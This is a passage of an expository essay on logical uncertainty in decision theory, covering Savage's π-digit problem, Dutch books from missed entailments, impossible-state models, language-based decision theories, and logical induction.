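But one of the two answers is arithmetically false, so no list containing it describes a possible world. Splitting a logically possible state into finer ones never produces a state with a different digit. Savage came close to this point in 1954, when he included the complete decimal expansion of π in a list of things a person might be uncertain about, alongside eggs and the temperature in Chicago. He called it "a little anomalous", because the person could find out anything he didn't know about π by thinking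 hard enough. If the "world" is the expansion of π, it has only one logically possible state. To get more, we would have to admit impossible states, in which some mathematical falsehood holds.

One might instead say that the uncertainty is about a physical object, such as a computer that will display the digit when it finishes. "The display will show an even digit" and "the display will show an odd digit" are then ordinary states. This works for someone who knows little about the computer. But if a programmer knows exactly what program it is running, and that it will run correctly, her knowledge logically implies what the display will show. Only one of the states is then consistent with what she knows, even though she may be no better than anyone else at naming the digit.

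### Adding one, 587 times

Manfred introduces the problem with a robot that must bet on the last digit of the 3^^^3-th prime, where 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high. Nobody will ever calculate this digit, but it must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and it seems sensible to give each a probability of 1/4. Manfred objects that giving any probability to a wrong answer is logically equivalent to giving probability to 0 = 1. A commenter replies that this would be a mistake only if the robot knew which answers were wrong. That is a fair defense of the robot, but the standard rules of probability depend on which claims are equivalent, whether or not the robot knows they are.

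His later example needs only primary-school arithmetic. A calculator works out 298 + 587 by adding one at a time. It goes from 298 to 299, then to 300, and after 587 steps it reaches 885. Now imagine an agent who is certain of the starting point and of every step, but gives "298 + 587 = 885" a probability of 0.5. Let Tₖ be the claim that k steps from 298 lead to the number the calculator shows after k steps. The laws of probability require

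P(Tₖ₊₁) ≥ P(Tₖ) + P(if Tₖ, then Tₖ₊₁) − 1.

If both probabilities on the right are 1, then so is P(Tₖ₊₁). The agent starts with P(T₀) = 1, so the probability stays at 1 through all 587 steps to the final sum. To give the final sum a probability of 0.5, she must become less than certain at some step. For example, she might be sure that 298 + 100 = 398 but give 298 + 101 = 399 a probability of only 0.5. That would be very strange, because she only has to add one to both sides of the first equation to get the second.

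She could instead spread her doubt over all 587 steps. By the same inequality, her doubts about the individual steps must add up to at least 0.5, or about 0.00085 per step on average. This is a believable description of a tired person who may have miscounted, but the standard theory doesn't allow it, because each step is also a truth of arithmetic and the theory requires certainty about each. Most people who haven't yet done a sum would be certain of any step if asked, but have never put all the steps together. No assignment of probabilities that obeys the standard laws can represent this.

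### Savage and the cost of thinking

Savage's *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) began as a talk at a symposium of the American Philosophical Association. He left out the difficulties he thought he could answer and discussed those that puzzled him, which he took as reasons to improve the theory rather than abandon it for a rival account of probability.

One of the difficulties was a bet on a remote digit of π. Hacking (2012) opens his reply in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* with a passage in which Savage admits that someone who fully followed the theory would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The postulates imply that a person should act on all the logical consequences of what she knows. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to paradox. He was inclined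 to expect a paradox but couldn't prove it.

Savage's theory can't tell us when a calculation is worth its cost, although people make this judgement whenever they decide to stop checking their work. The theory gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0 or 1, so the result of the calculation is already certain and learning it is worth nothing. If the probability could be 0.5, we could value the calculation as we valued the commuter's weather forecast. Suppose the ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the digit is even. Buying it without calculating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $4 = $1. If the woman calculates the digit first, she will buy only if it is even, which is worth 0.5 × $6 = $3 before we subtract the cost of the calculation. So she should calculate if it costs her less than $2, and otherwise just buy the ticket.

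The mathematician George Pólya had sketched a theory of how evidence makes mathematical conjectures more or less plausible. In his earlier footnote about decidable propositions, Savage concluded that this theory could never become fully formal, though he noted that de Finetti seemed more optimistic. In the second edition he added that Hacking had argued that a formal theory was possible.

Such a theory is appealing because ordinary probability calculations often seem to work for mathematics. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines that you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you give it a 0.5 probability of being right. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero. You think there was a 0.1 chance that the formula would be wrong and still pass this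 test, so your probability that it is right should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. This looks like a textbook use of Bayes' rule, even though you already knew the area of a ring and the friend has told you nothing about the physical world. In Savage's theory, however, the formula had a probability of 0 or 1 from the beginning.

### A guaranteed loss

A bettor who overlooks a logical connection can agree to a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A commenter on Manfred's posts gave an example in which claim A entails claim B, but the person setting the prices hasn't noticed.

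Suppose a sealed envelope contains a whole number n. Let A be "n is even" and B be "n² × (n + 1) is divisible by 4". A entails B, because the square of an even number is divisible by 4. The seller hasn't noticed this. She gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so she gives "A and B" a probability of 0.25. She charges $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false, and $0.25 for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. Both prices seem fair to her, and she sells both tickets for a total of $0.75.

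| Case | Her probability | Pays on "not A" | Pays on "A and B" | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is false | 0.5 | $1 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| A and B are both true | 0.25 | $0 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| A is true and B is false | 0.25 | $0 | $0 | +$0.75 |

Her probabilities give an expected result of −0.125 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0, but the last row can't happen. She pays out exactly $1 whatever number is in the envelope, for a net loss of $0.25.

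The commenter wasn't convinced that this made the seller irrational, since a buyer with better information about ordinary facts could do the same to her. Suppose A is "Alder wins the first race" and B is "Birch wins the second". The buyer has learned that the jockeys have arranged for Birch to win the second race if Alder wins the first. The seller doesn't know this and sets the same prices as before. The buyer again makes a guaranteed profit of $0.25, and the seller can't tell the two situations apart. Why should we call her incoherent in one case and merely uninformed in the other?

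The cases differ in whether the seller's information rules out a gain. Nothing she knows about the horses rules out a win for Alder followed by a loss for Birch, which would leave her $0.75 better off. The buyer's profit is certain only given a fact that the seller has no way to deduce. With the envelope, her loss follows from the meanings of "even" and "divisible", so she could have deduced it without learning anything new about the envelope.

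This difference seems real, but it matters most to someone who treats coherence as a standard for an ideal reasoner. Savage wanted his postulates to help him police his own decisions, and a person can only police inconsistencies she can detect. In the case of n² × (n + 1), she can notice the entailment with a moment's thought. But if a theorem's shortest proof is a thousand pages long, advising her to notice the entailment is about as useful as advising her to find out about the jockeys.

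A bet on a single digit of π shows how demanding the strict standard is. Suppose someone sells ten tickets at $0.10 each, one for each possible value of the millionth digit, and the correct one pays $1. The prices add up to $1, so a customer who hasn't calculated the digit can't see any combination that guarantees a profit. A customer who has calculated it buys the correct ticket and gains $0.90. Ordinarily we would say she used her superior knowledge, like someone who has peeked inside one of ten boxes. But if every state must be logically possible, selling that ticket is a guaranteed loss, because it pays $1 in every state.

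### Weaker standards

Hacking responds by weakening the usual axiom, which requires a person to be certain of every logical truth. On his proposal, she has to be certain only of those she knows to be true. The relevant possibilities are the ones open as far as she can tell, and some of them may be logically impossible. A set of bets then shows that she is irrational only if it loses in every possibility open to her.

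By this standard, the seller with the envelope is coherent. She can't yet rule out "A is true and B is false", and in that case she would win. Once she notices that A entails B, she can rule that case out, and she has to give "A and B" the same probability as A. The person halfway through a calculation is also coherent, and her probabilities may change as she works, without any new evidence about the world.

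Because this standard is so lenient, its requirements depend on how much the person has worked out. Someone who is certain of all 587 steps but has never combined them may still treat 298 + 587 = 885 as an open question. That is right for a person who hasn't done the sum. But if she doesn't have to draw even obvious conclusions, a person who never draws any could have almost any probabilities and still count as coherent. Hacking's standard can describe a bettor who hasn't calculated a digit of π, but we would need further principles to say whether she should give each possible digit a probability of 1/10 rather than, say, give 9/10 to seven.

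Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, start from what they call Savage's challenge, which is to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing. They set the problem in a game of de Finetti's, in which a person announces a fair price for each of several quantities and an opponent decides which to buy and which to sell at those prices. If logic fixes the value of a quantity, as it does for a digit of π, the person can avoid a guaranteed loss only by announcing that value as the price.

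They discuss two existing replies. One relaxes the requirement that the collection of events contain every logical combination of its members, so that a person can have probabilities for some claims without having them for every claim built from those. The other uses I. J. Good's Statistician's Stooge, an imaginary assistant who keeps some information from the statistician. Suppose the assistant picks one of the first million digits of π at random and won't say which. "The digit he picked is even" is then an ordinary uncertain event with a probability close to one half. But a bettor who knows that the digit is the millionth has to ignore this to adopt that probability, which violates the principle of total evidence, the requirement that she use everything she knows.

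Seidenfeld and colleagues instead accept that the logically uncertain person is incoherent, and propose measuring how incoherent she is. A *rate of incoherence* is the loss an opponent can guarantee, divided by the size of the bets. If we use the total of the prizes, one of several measures of size, the seller with the envelope loses $0.25 on two tickets with $1 prizes, a rate of 12.5%. Selling a ticket that pays $1 on the correct digit of π for $0.10 gives a rate of 90%. If the seller then calculates the digit but charges $0.99 to allow for a mistake, the rate falls to 1%. She is still incoherent by the strict standard, but the rate lets us describe her thinking as an improvement, which we couldn't do if we only classed people as coherent or incoherent.

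The rate is harder for the bettor herself to use as a guide. She can't work out her own rate on the digit ticket unless she knows the digit, and by then she no longer needs the guide. The rate seems most useful to someone who already knows the answer, or for connections like the one between A and B, which the bettor can discover before she knows whether either is true.

### Unawareness

The seller's ignorance of the link between A and B differs from what decision theorists call unawareness, in which an agent's set of states or consequences leaves something out. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, describes a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's states are not exhaustive if he never thinks of tsunamis, and they are too coarse if he considers a tsunami but not which coast it might strike.

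More states, or finer ones, repair both faults. One of Dietrich's rules is that the probabilities of events the agent was already considering keep their proportions when awareness grows. Suppose the planner gave calm weather 0.9 and storms 0.1, and then realises there is a 0.02 chance of a tsunami. He should now give calm weather 0.882 and storms 0.098, which are still in the ratio of nine to one. (The figures are invented.)

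The woman with the ticket on π already has both possibilities in mind, that the digit is even and that it is odd, and she understands each. Calculating the digit would rule out one of them rather than add a new one. Adding logically possible states would not help her, because the digit is the same in all of them.

Unawareness and logical uncertainty can occur together. Before anyone asks her, the seller may never have considered whether A entails B, which is a form of unawareness. Asking her removes the unawareness, but if she then can't work out the answer, she is logically uncertain.

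### Claims the axioms do not settle

Savage's footnote was only about *decidable* propositions. Some claims about whole numbers are undecidable from a given set of axioms, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Kurt Gödel proved that if the usual axioms, those of Peano arithmetic, are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency.

Standard probability theory can represent this sort of uncertainty. A *model* of the axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. An undecidable claim is true in some models and false in others. If we use models as states, a bet on the claim pays out in some states and not in others, so it isn't a constant act. According to a theorem that Yuan reports and believes is due to Gaifman, someone's probabilities match a probability distribution over models if and only if she gives every axiom a probability of 1, gives equivalent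 claims the same probability, and divides the probability of any claim between the case where a second claim holds and the case where it doesn't. Her probability for each claim is then the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution. If she later becomes convinced that Peano arithmetic is consistent, she can drop the models in which it isn't and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as she would after any other observation.

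The millionth digit of π can be proved from the axioms, so it is the same in every model, just as 298 + 587 = 885 is true in every model. Yuan concludes that this kind of coherence is too strong to capture uncertainty about digits. He contrasts it with logical induction, which assigns probabilities that can change as an algorithm finds more proofs.

Nobody knows which kind of uncertainty many famous conjectures involve. If the axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, then it is true in every model and a bet on it is a constant act. If they neither prove nor refute it, the bet is an ordinary act whose consequence varies from state to state. A mathematician who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 is usually also unsure whether the axioms settle it.

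## Impossible states and acts described in a language

Every state in Savage's theory is logically possible, so a bet on a digit of π is a constant act. Any theory that represents beliefs with states must therefore assume either that the agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows, or that some of the states are inconsistent. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) credits this point to *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka, 1975), among others. Hintikka called the inconsistent states "impossible possible worlds". No world could be like them, but the agent has not ruled them out.

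Lipman adds impossible states to decision theory. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) instead start from descriptions of the agent's options and then construct the states.

### Adding impossible states

In Lipman's example, someone chooses between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit isn't 1. A person who takes the $100 evidently thinks the box might be empty, although that is logically impossible.

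We could simply add impossible states to Savage's theory and leave the rest alone. Lipman gives three reasons not to:

1. The agent would have many more acts to compare. To allow for bets on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, he counts at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible. It would be odd to model a limited reasoner by giving her a far larger task.
2. We would need a reason to include some impossibilities and not others, such as a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200.
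3. Savage's axioms require sensible preferences given any event. Suppose there are three envelopes, a, b and c. One such event would be that a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

Lipman therefore starts with only the possible states, and with the agent's preferences after it receives various consistent pieces of information. He derives the impossible states from these preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities and utilities.

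For example, suppose an envelope contains a card showing either 885 or 895. A woman can choose between $6 and a ticket that pays $10 if the card shows 885. If someone tells her that the card shows 885, she takes the ticket, but if someone tells her that it shows the sum of 298 and 587, which she hasn't worked out, she takes the $6. The two messages are logically equivalent, so in Savage's theory they would rule out the same states, and she would have to make the same choice after either.

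Lipman counts an agent as recognising that two messages are equivalent if they are equivalent and she has the same preferences after each. This woman doesn't recognise it, so we need a state in which one message is true and the other false:

| State | Logically possible? | Probability (invented) | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card shows 885, which is the sum | yes | 0.4 | $10 |
| The card shows 895, which is not the sum | yes | 0.2 | $0 |
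| The card shows 895, which is the sum | no | 0.4 | $0 |

Before she hears anything, the ticket is worth $4 to her. "The card shows 885" leaves only the top row, so the ticket is then worth $10. "The card shows the sum" leaves the top and bottom rows, which are equally likely, so the ticket is worth $5 and she prefers the $6.

There is no row in which the card shows 885 but 885 is not the sum. Once she knows that the card shows 885, being told that it shows the sum wouldn't change her preferences. Lipman treats one message as at least as informative as another if adding the second to the first doesn't change her preferences. In his construction, every state that fits the more informative message must also fit the less informative one.

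He proves that a suitable set of states exists if and only if this relation meets two conditions. It must be transitive, and a message must be at least as informative as a set of facts exactly when it is at least as informative as each fact in the set. If a utility function can also represent her preferences after each message, and one of two technical conditions holds, she maximises expected utility on the enlarged set of states. The enlarged set is not unique.

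### What an act yields in an impossible state

Lipman's acts are still functions from possible states to consequences. The representation includes a function h that extends each act f to the impossible states. In possible states, h(f) has the same consequences as f. In the impossible state above, it seems natural for the ticket to pay nothing, since the card shows 895, but the theorem doesn't require this.

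This creates a problem if we add a second ticket, which pays $10 if the card shows the sum of 298 and 587. It pays the same as the original ticket in both possible states, so the two tickets are the same act, and h can extend that act in only one way. But in the impossible state, the original ticket should pay nothing and the new one $10. Lipman's theory can therefore represent someone who reacts differently to the two messages, but not someone who values the two tickets differently. His own example has the same problem. The box is the same function as a certain $200 in the possible states, so the theory can rank the box below $100 only by ranking a certain $200 below $100 too. Lipman suggests one could instead define acts as functions from pieces of information to consequences, but he left this for future work.

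Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, avoids the problem with "extended states", each consisting of an ordinary state and a separately listed consequence for each available act. An extended state is impossible if any listed consequence differs from the true one. Someone buying insurance, for example, may know the formula for her final wealth without having calculated it for every policy. She then considers extended states with the same disaster but different final wealth. The two tickets can now pay different amounts in the same extended state because each has its own entry in the list. This resembles the earlier construction of states from basic actions, except that some entries are now mathematically false. Cozic leaves open which conditions on preferences would produce a representation theorem for this model.

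Cozic also shows how an agent can learn logic by eliminating states. Suppose there are four possible states, one for each combination of sunny or not and windy or not, each with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/2 goes to an impossible state in which "it is sunny" is true but "it is sunny or windy" is false. The agent then gives "sunny" a probability of 3/4 and "sunny or windy" only 3/8. When she realises that the first claim implies the second, she drops the impossible state and rescales the rest by Bayes' rule, which changes the two probabilities to 1/2 and 3/4. The woman with the ticket can do the same if she works out the sum before hearing anything about the card. She drops the bottom row, and her probability that the card shows 885 rises from 0.4 to 2/3.

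### Do impossible states rule anything out?

The theory is not compatible with all behaviour, even if any sentence can be true in an impossible state and an act can have any consequence there. Lipman's two conditions exclude some behaviour, but unfortunately much of what they exclude is ordinary.

Suppose an agent has time for only one step of reasoning. She can deduce I′ from message I, and she could deduce I″ from I′, but she never reaches I″ from I alone. Lipman acknowledges that such an agent would violate transitivity. She is like the person who is certain of each of 587 additions of one but hasn't put them together. The other condition excludes someone who learns each of two facts from a message but not their combination.

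By contrast, the theory hardly restricts how an agent ranks acts after a single message. She could even prefer a certain $5 to a certain $10, as long as the message leaves her unsure which possible state obtains. This is because h can assign the certain $10 a terrible consequence in an impossible state. Lipman requires the possible states to keep some probability, since the representation would otherwise be almost trivial.

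He also points out that extra states can "rectify" violations of the sure-thing principle, even for an agent who makes no logical mistakes. Take Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. Add a state in which "the ball is not red" is true but neither "it is green" nor "it is blue" is. Let red have probability 1/3, green and blue 1/6 each, and the new state 1/3. In the new state, let each bet pay whichever is lower of what it pays on green and on blue. With a $100 prize, the expected values are:

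| Bet | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $33 |
| Green | $17 |
| Red or blue | $50 |
| Green or blue | $67 |

Someone who prefers red to green, but "green or blue" to "red or blue", therefore violates P2 on the original set of states but maximises expected utility on the larger one. So an impossible state in the representation is not by itself evidence that the agent has failed to work something out.

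The objection therefore seems largely right about preferences after any one message, but wrong about how preferences after different messages must fit together. One could strengthen the theory by restricting h, as Lipman suggests, or by assuming more about the agent's reasoning. He considers an agent who always sees when one sentence implies another, and shows that we can then build every impossible state from sentences that possible states have in common. But this is too strong for our example, because the woman would have to see that "the card shows the sum" implies "the card shows 885". Cozic calls models with impossible states "frameworks, and not theories", because they can describe logical ignorance but don't specify which mistakes people make. He adds that his agent, however poor her logic, always finds the act that her decision rule recommends.

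### Programs as the objects of choice

Blume and colleagues doubt that most decision problems come with a set of states. For example, an investor thinks about whether to buy shares if her broker recommends them, and the analyst, not the investor, translates this into states and consequences. In their theory, the agent ranks descriptions of what she might do, written in a simple programming language.

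The language starts with a finite list of *primitive tests*, which are sentences that are either true or false, and a finite list of *primitive choices*, such as "take the $6". We can combine tests using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then

if t then a else b

is also a choice. Since a and b can themselves contain tests, programs can be as long as we like. A second version of the language adds randomisation, so that "a with probability r, otherwise b" is also a choice.

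The agent also has a *theory*, which here means a set of tests that she takes to be true. An *atom* assigns true or false to every primitive test. With n primitive tests there are 2ⁿ atoms, though her theory may exclude some of them. Each program assigns a primitive choice to every atom, and we find that choice by following the program's instructions.

The main axiom is called *cancellation*. Take two lists of programs, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. Suppose that at every atom her theory allows, the two lists lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times. The axiom then requires that

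if aᵢ ≽ bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then bₙ ≽ aₙ.

The lists have the same contents overall, so she can't prefer the a-program in every pair. Here is how the axiom works with two pairs:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | if t then x else z | if t then y else z |
| Second pair | if t then y else w | if t then x else w |

Each column contains x and y once when t is true, and z and w once when t is false. So if she ranks a₁ at least as high as b₁, she must rank b₂ at least as high as a₂. This requirement is P2 applied to programs.

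Cancellation requires more than transitivity and P2. Suppose someone prefers a gold medal on heads and silver on tails to the reverse, and prefers silver on heads and bronze on tails to the reverse. Cancellation then requires her to like gold on heads and bronze on tails at least as much as the reverse. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking that is transitive and satisfies P2 but violates this requirement.

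Their theorem is that if an agent can compare any two of the programs under consideration, her preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function for which she ranks programs by expected utility. In this representation, each test corresponds to an event and each program to a function from states to outcomes. The states can be the atoms her theory allows. If she can't compare some programs, a stronger form of cancellation gives a set of probability and utility pairs, and she ranks program a at least as high as program b when a's expected utility is at least as high as b's under every pair.

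Unlike Savage's theorem, this one works with finitely many programs, and the analyst can choose which to include. For example, the analyst can leave out the grammatical program "If the egg is good then use the bowl, else use the saucer" if the cook cannot carry it out.

The disadvantage is that we can't infer much about her beliefs from the theorem. The proof starts by assigning a number v(s, x) to each atom s and primitive choice x, such that she ranks programs by the sum of these numbers. We can then choose any probabilities P(s) that are positive for every atom, if we let the outcome be "x in s" and give it the utility v(s, x)/P(s). This is the same rescaling that let one set of preferences fit two cooks with different beliefs about an egg. Blume and colleagues accept that an expected-utility representation makes sense as an account of beliefs and desires only if we have some other reason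 for choosing these outcomes.

For bets, it is natural to fix the outcomes in advance as sums of money. They also prove a theorem for outcomes fixed in advance, but only for the language with randomisation and with further axioms. Among other things, these axioms require that the agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes and ranks them the same way whatever test she supposes true.

### Equivalent programs with different values

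The two tickets are now different objects of choice:

if the card shows 885 then $10 else $0
if the card shows the sum of 298 and 587 then $10 else $0.

If money is worth the same to her in every state, then with the earlier probabilities the first ticket is worth 0.4 × $10 = $4 and the second is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8. So she would choose the second ticket over $6, and $6 over the first ticket. This is consistent with cancellation because her theory doesn't include the claim that the two tests are equivalent. If she adds that claim, that rules out the state in which 895 is the sum, and both tickets are worth about $6.67. Cancellation then requires her to be indifferent between them, because programs that are equivalent according to her theory lead to the same primitive choice at every atom.

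Blume and colleagues use this to explain *framing effects*, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions of a problem. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group learned how many of 100 patients survive:

| Treatment | Survive the treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
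| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Of the people who saw these survival figures, 18% preferred radiation. Of those who saw the same results as numbers of deaths, such as 10 of 100 patients dying during or soon after surgery, 44% did. In the programming language, "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" are different tests. Someone whose theory doesn't connect them can choose surgery when given the first description and radiation when given the second, and still maximise expected utility.

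In another experiment, people would pay more for insurance that covers hospitalisation for any disease than for insurance that covers it for any reason. They apparently didn't recognise that the second policy covers everything the first does. A missed equivalence is a plausible explanation for the insurance result, but seems less plausible for the cancer figures. Most people would agree at once that if 90 of 100 patients survive, 10 die, but some might still find the second description more frightening.

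So far, the agent may be ignorant of arithmetic but not of elementary logic. For example, she must be indifferent between a program that tests t and one that tests "not not t". Blume and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing non-standard states, in which the truth of a complex test need not follow from the truth of its parts. They restrict the programs to a finite list of tests and let a state be any assignment of true or false to those tests. The same theorems then hold.

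In this version, however, a theory made up only of tests rules out too little, because a state that makes every test true, including both t and "not t", is compatible with any such theory. Blume and colleagues therefore allow rules that link sets of tests, such as one that makes "t₁ and t₂" true in exactly the states where "t₂ and t₁" is. The analyst can then specify which parts of logic the agent has mastered, so the theory is less permissive than one with unrestricted impossible states.

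### Actions described only by a result

In that theory, primitive choices such as "take the $6" have no internal structure. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) replaces them with actions of the form do(φ), which means making the sentence φ true. For example, a policy-maker might consider do(φ) where φ is "the minimum wage is $15". This sentence doesn't specify whether businesses will close or automate jobs, so do(φ) alone doesn't determine a consequence.

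They fill the gap with an idea that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used for statements about what would have happened. A *selection function* c takes a state s and a sentence φ and returns the state closest to s in which φ is true. The action is then the function

do(φ)(s) = c(s, φ).

Consequences are therefore also states. If φ is already true, the closest state is s itself and nothing changes. Jeffrey's theory would average over the ways φ could come true, whereas Bjorndahl and Halpern choose one for each starting state. Two policy-makers who agree on all the probabilities and utilities can still disagree about the minimum wage because they differ on which state is closest.

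We learn from an agent's preferences what she considers closest. Let X and Y be complete descriptions of the world, and let W describe how things are now. If she is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X), given W, then we count X as at least as close to W as Y is. She may be indifferent because she imagines X when she considers making "X or Y" true. She may also be indifferent because X and Y are equally good, in which case the theorem lets us break the tie either way.

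The theorem assumes that her preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation, along with three further axioms:

1. Making φ true only in situations where it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
2. If φ is equivalent to "φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₙ", then in each fully described situation there is some φᵢ such that she is indifferent between do(φ) and do(φᵢ). The same holds for any sentence that φᵢ implies and that implies φ.
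3. Closeness is transitive.

If all these conditions hold, there are states, a selection function, a probability and a utility function for which she maximises expected utility. Each state in the proof records how things are and how they were before the action, because the value of a result may depend on where she started.

The proof also assumes that she can rank do(X) for every complete description X, and do(X or Y) for every pair. It therefore again needs something like Savage's constant acts, since do(X) makes the same description true whatever the starting state. If the language includes sentences about the card, one such action would make the card show 895 and make 895 the sum of 298 and 587. She would have to rank this action against $6, although Lipman derived his impossible states from preferences so that nobody would have to compare such acts. Bjorndahl and Halpern ask whether their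 theorem could do without some of these actions.

### The card in all three theories

In Bjorndahl and Halpern's language, the second ticket is "if the card shows the sum of 298 and 587, then do(she is $10 richer)", and otherwise she does nothing. If the card shows the sum, the closest state in which she is $10 richer is presumably one where the card hasn't changed.

| | Lipman | Blume and colleagues | Bjorndahl and Halpern |
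|---|---|---|---|
| State | one of the two possible cases, or the added case in which 895 is the sum | an answer to every test, provided her theory allows it | a complete description of how things are and how they were |
| Act | a function on the two possible cases, which h extends to the third | a program, which the theorem turns into a function | a program built from actions of the form do(φ) |
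| Consequence | an amount of money | constructed in the proof, or money with further axioms | another state |
| Can equivalent messages lead to different choices? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can equivalent tickets have different values? | no | yes | yes |

For bets on mathematics, Blume and colleagues' theory seems the most useful of the three, because it distinguishes the tickets without requiring the woman to consider changing arithmetic. But it doesn't specify what probability she should give the sum before working it out.

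*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents who can't follow a decision tree to its end, and so cut some branches short. At each cut, they put a number for how good the position seems in place of a consequence. Chess programs that use Monte Carlo tree search rely on such evaluations. The woman might similarly value the second ticket at $8 without first describing a state in which 298 + 587 = 895.

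## Learning to value options without a state space

A chess program's evaluation of a position is useful only if it is roughly right. The program can get good evaluations by starting with poor ones and correcting them as results come in. Logical induction applies this idea to probabilities for mathematical claims, and the theory of bounded inductive rationality applies it to choices.

### Prices on sentences

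Under Hacking's weak standard of coherence, a bettor who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π may give a probability of 9/10 to its being seven. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a stronger standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can still meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.3, anyone may buy or sell its share for $0.30. The prices can change every day.

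A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* place buy and sell orders each day based on the prices. An efficient trader must compute its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price reaches a threshold.

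We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true or false to the sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these assignments are impossible states, since they can make a mathematical falsehood true until the deductive process rules it out. A trader *exploits* the prices if the value of its holdings, over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits them.

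Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, although a proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $5. By day 1,000 she has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and her profit keeps growing, so she exploits the prices.

By contrast, selling a $0.10 ticket on the correct digit of π does not violate this standard. A customer who has calculated the digit gains only once, and would have to keep finding mispriced digits to gain without limit.

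Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some algorithm produces prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Because a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, there are always prices at which those orders can't make a profit. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to one large combined trader and looks for prices at which the combined trader's orders can earn almost nothing.

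### What the prices guarantee about π

The sentence "the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a seven" is easy to write down, but the digit soon becomes very hard to calculate as n grows. Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out an infinite series of them with a different proportion of true ones. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $0.10.

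If the price stayed at $0.15 instead, a trader could sell these shares, collecting $0.15 for each and paying out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average profit of $0.05 per share. It would have to limit the number of unsettled shares, because the digits might all be sevens until proven otherwise. But it could keep repeating the trade as the proofs came in, and its profit would grow without bound. The price of each sentence still goes to $0 or $1 eventually, after the deductive process has settled that digit.

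The prices also come to fit logical relations before anyone has worked out the answers. Exactly one of the ten sentences that give the 2ⁿ-th digit each of its possible values must be true, so the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1. Similarly, if an efficient method generates an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof won't appear until long afterwards.

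In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms. Yuan considered this kind of coherence too strong for digits of π. A logical inductor can be uncertain about a digit because its prices become fully coherent only in the limit.

None of these guarantees applies to a particular day. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the price of "seven" stays within that margin of $0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues do not bound how late that day may be, so a price of $0.90 on day one million is consistent with their theorem.

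Even good prices can have a bad record for a long time. Suppose a billion consecutive sentences all depend on whether the same remote digit is even. Someone who can't calculate the digit should price each sentence at $0.50, but the sentences will turn out to be all true or all false.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. They credit Savage with the demand that a theory account for the resources that thinking uses, and admit that theirs doesn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that how the algorithm revises its probabilities isn't very transparent, so there may be a more principled account of this.

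Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. His example is a program that can read another program's code and must estimate how likely the other program is to cooperate before finding a proof either way. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concerns the limits of computable methods of assigning probabilities.

### Promises and tests

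A logical inductor puts prices on sentences but doesn't choose anything. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the agent instead estimates the reward of the option it chooses. It faces an infinite sequence of decision problems. In round t it sees a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An option is just a term in some language, such as "take the 0.60". The theory doesn't define what the agent would have received from the options it didn't choose.

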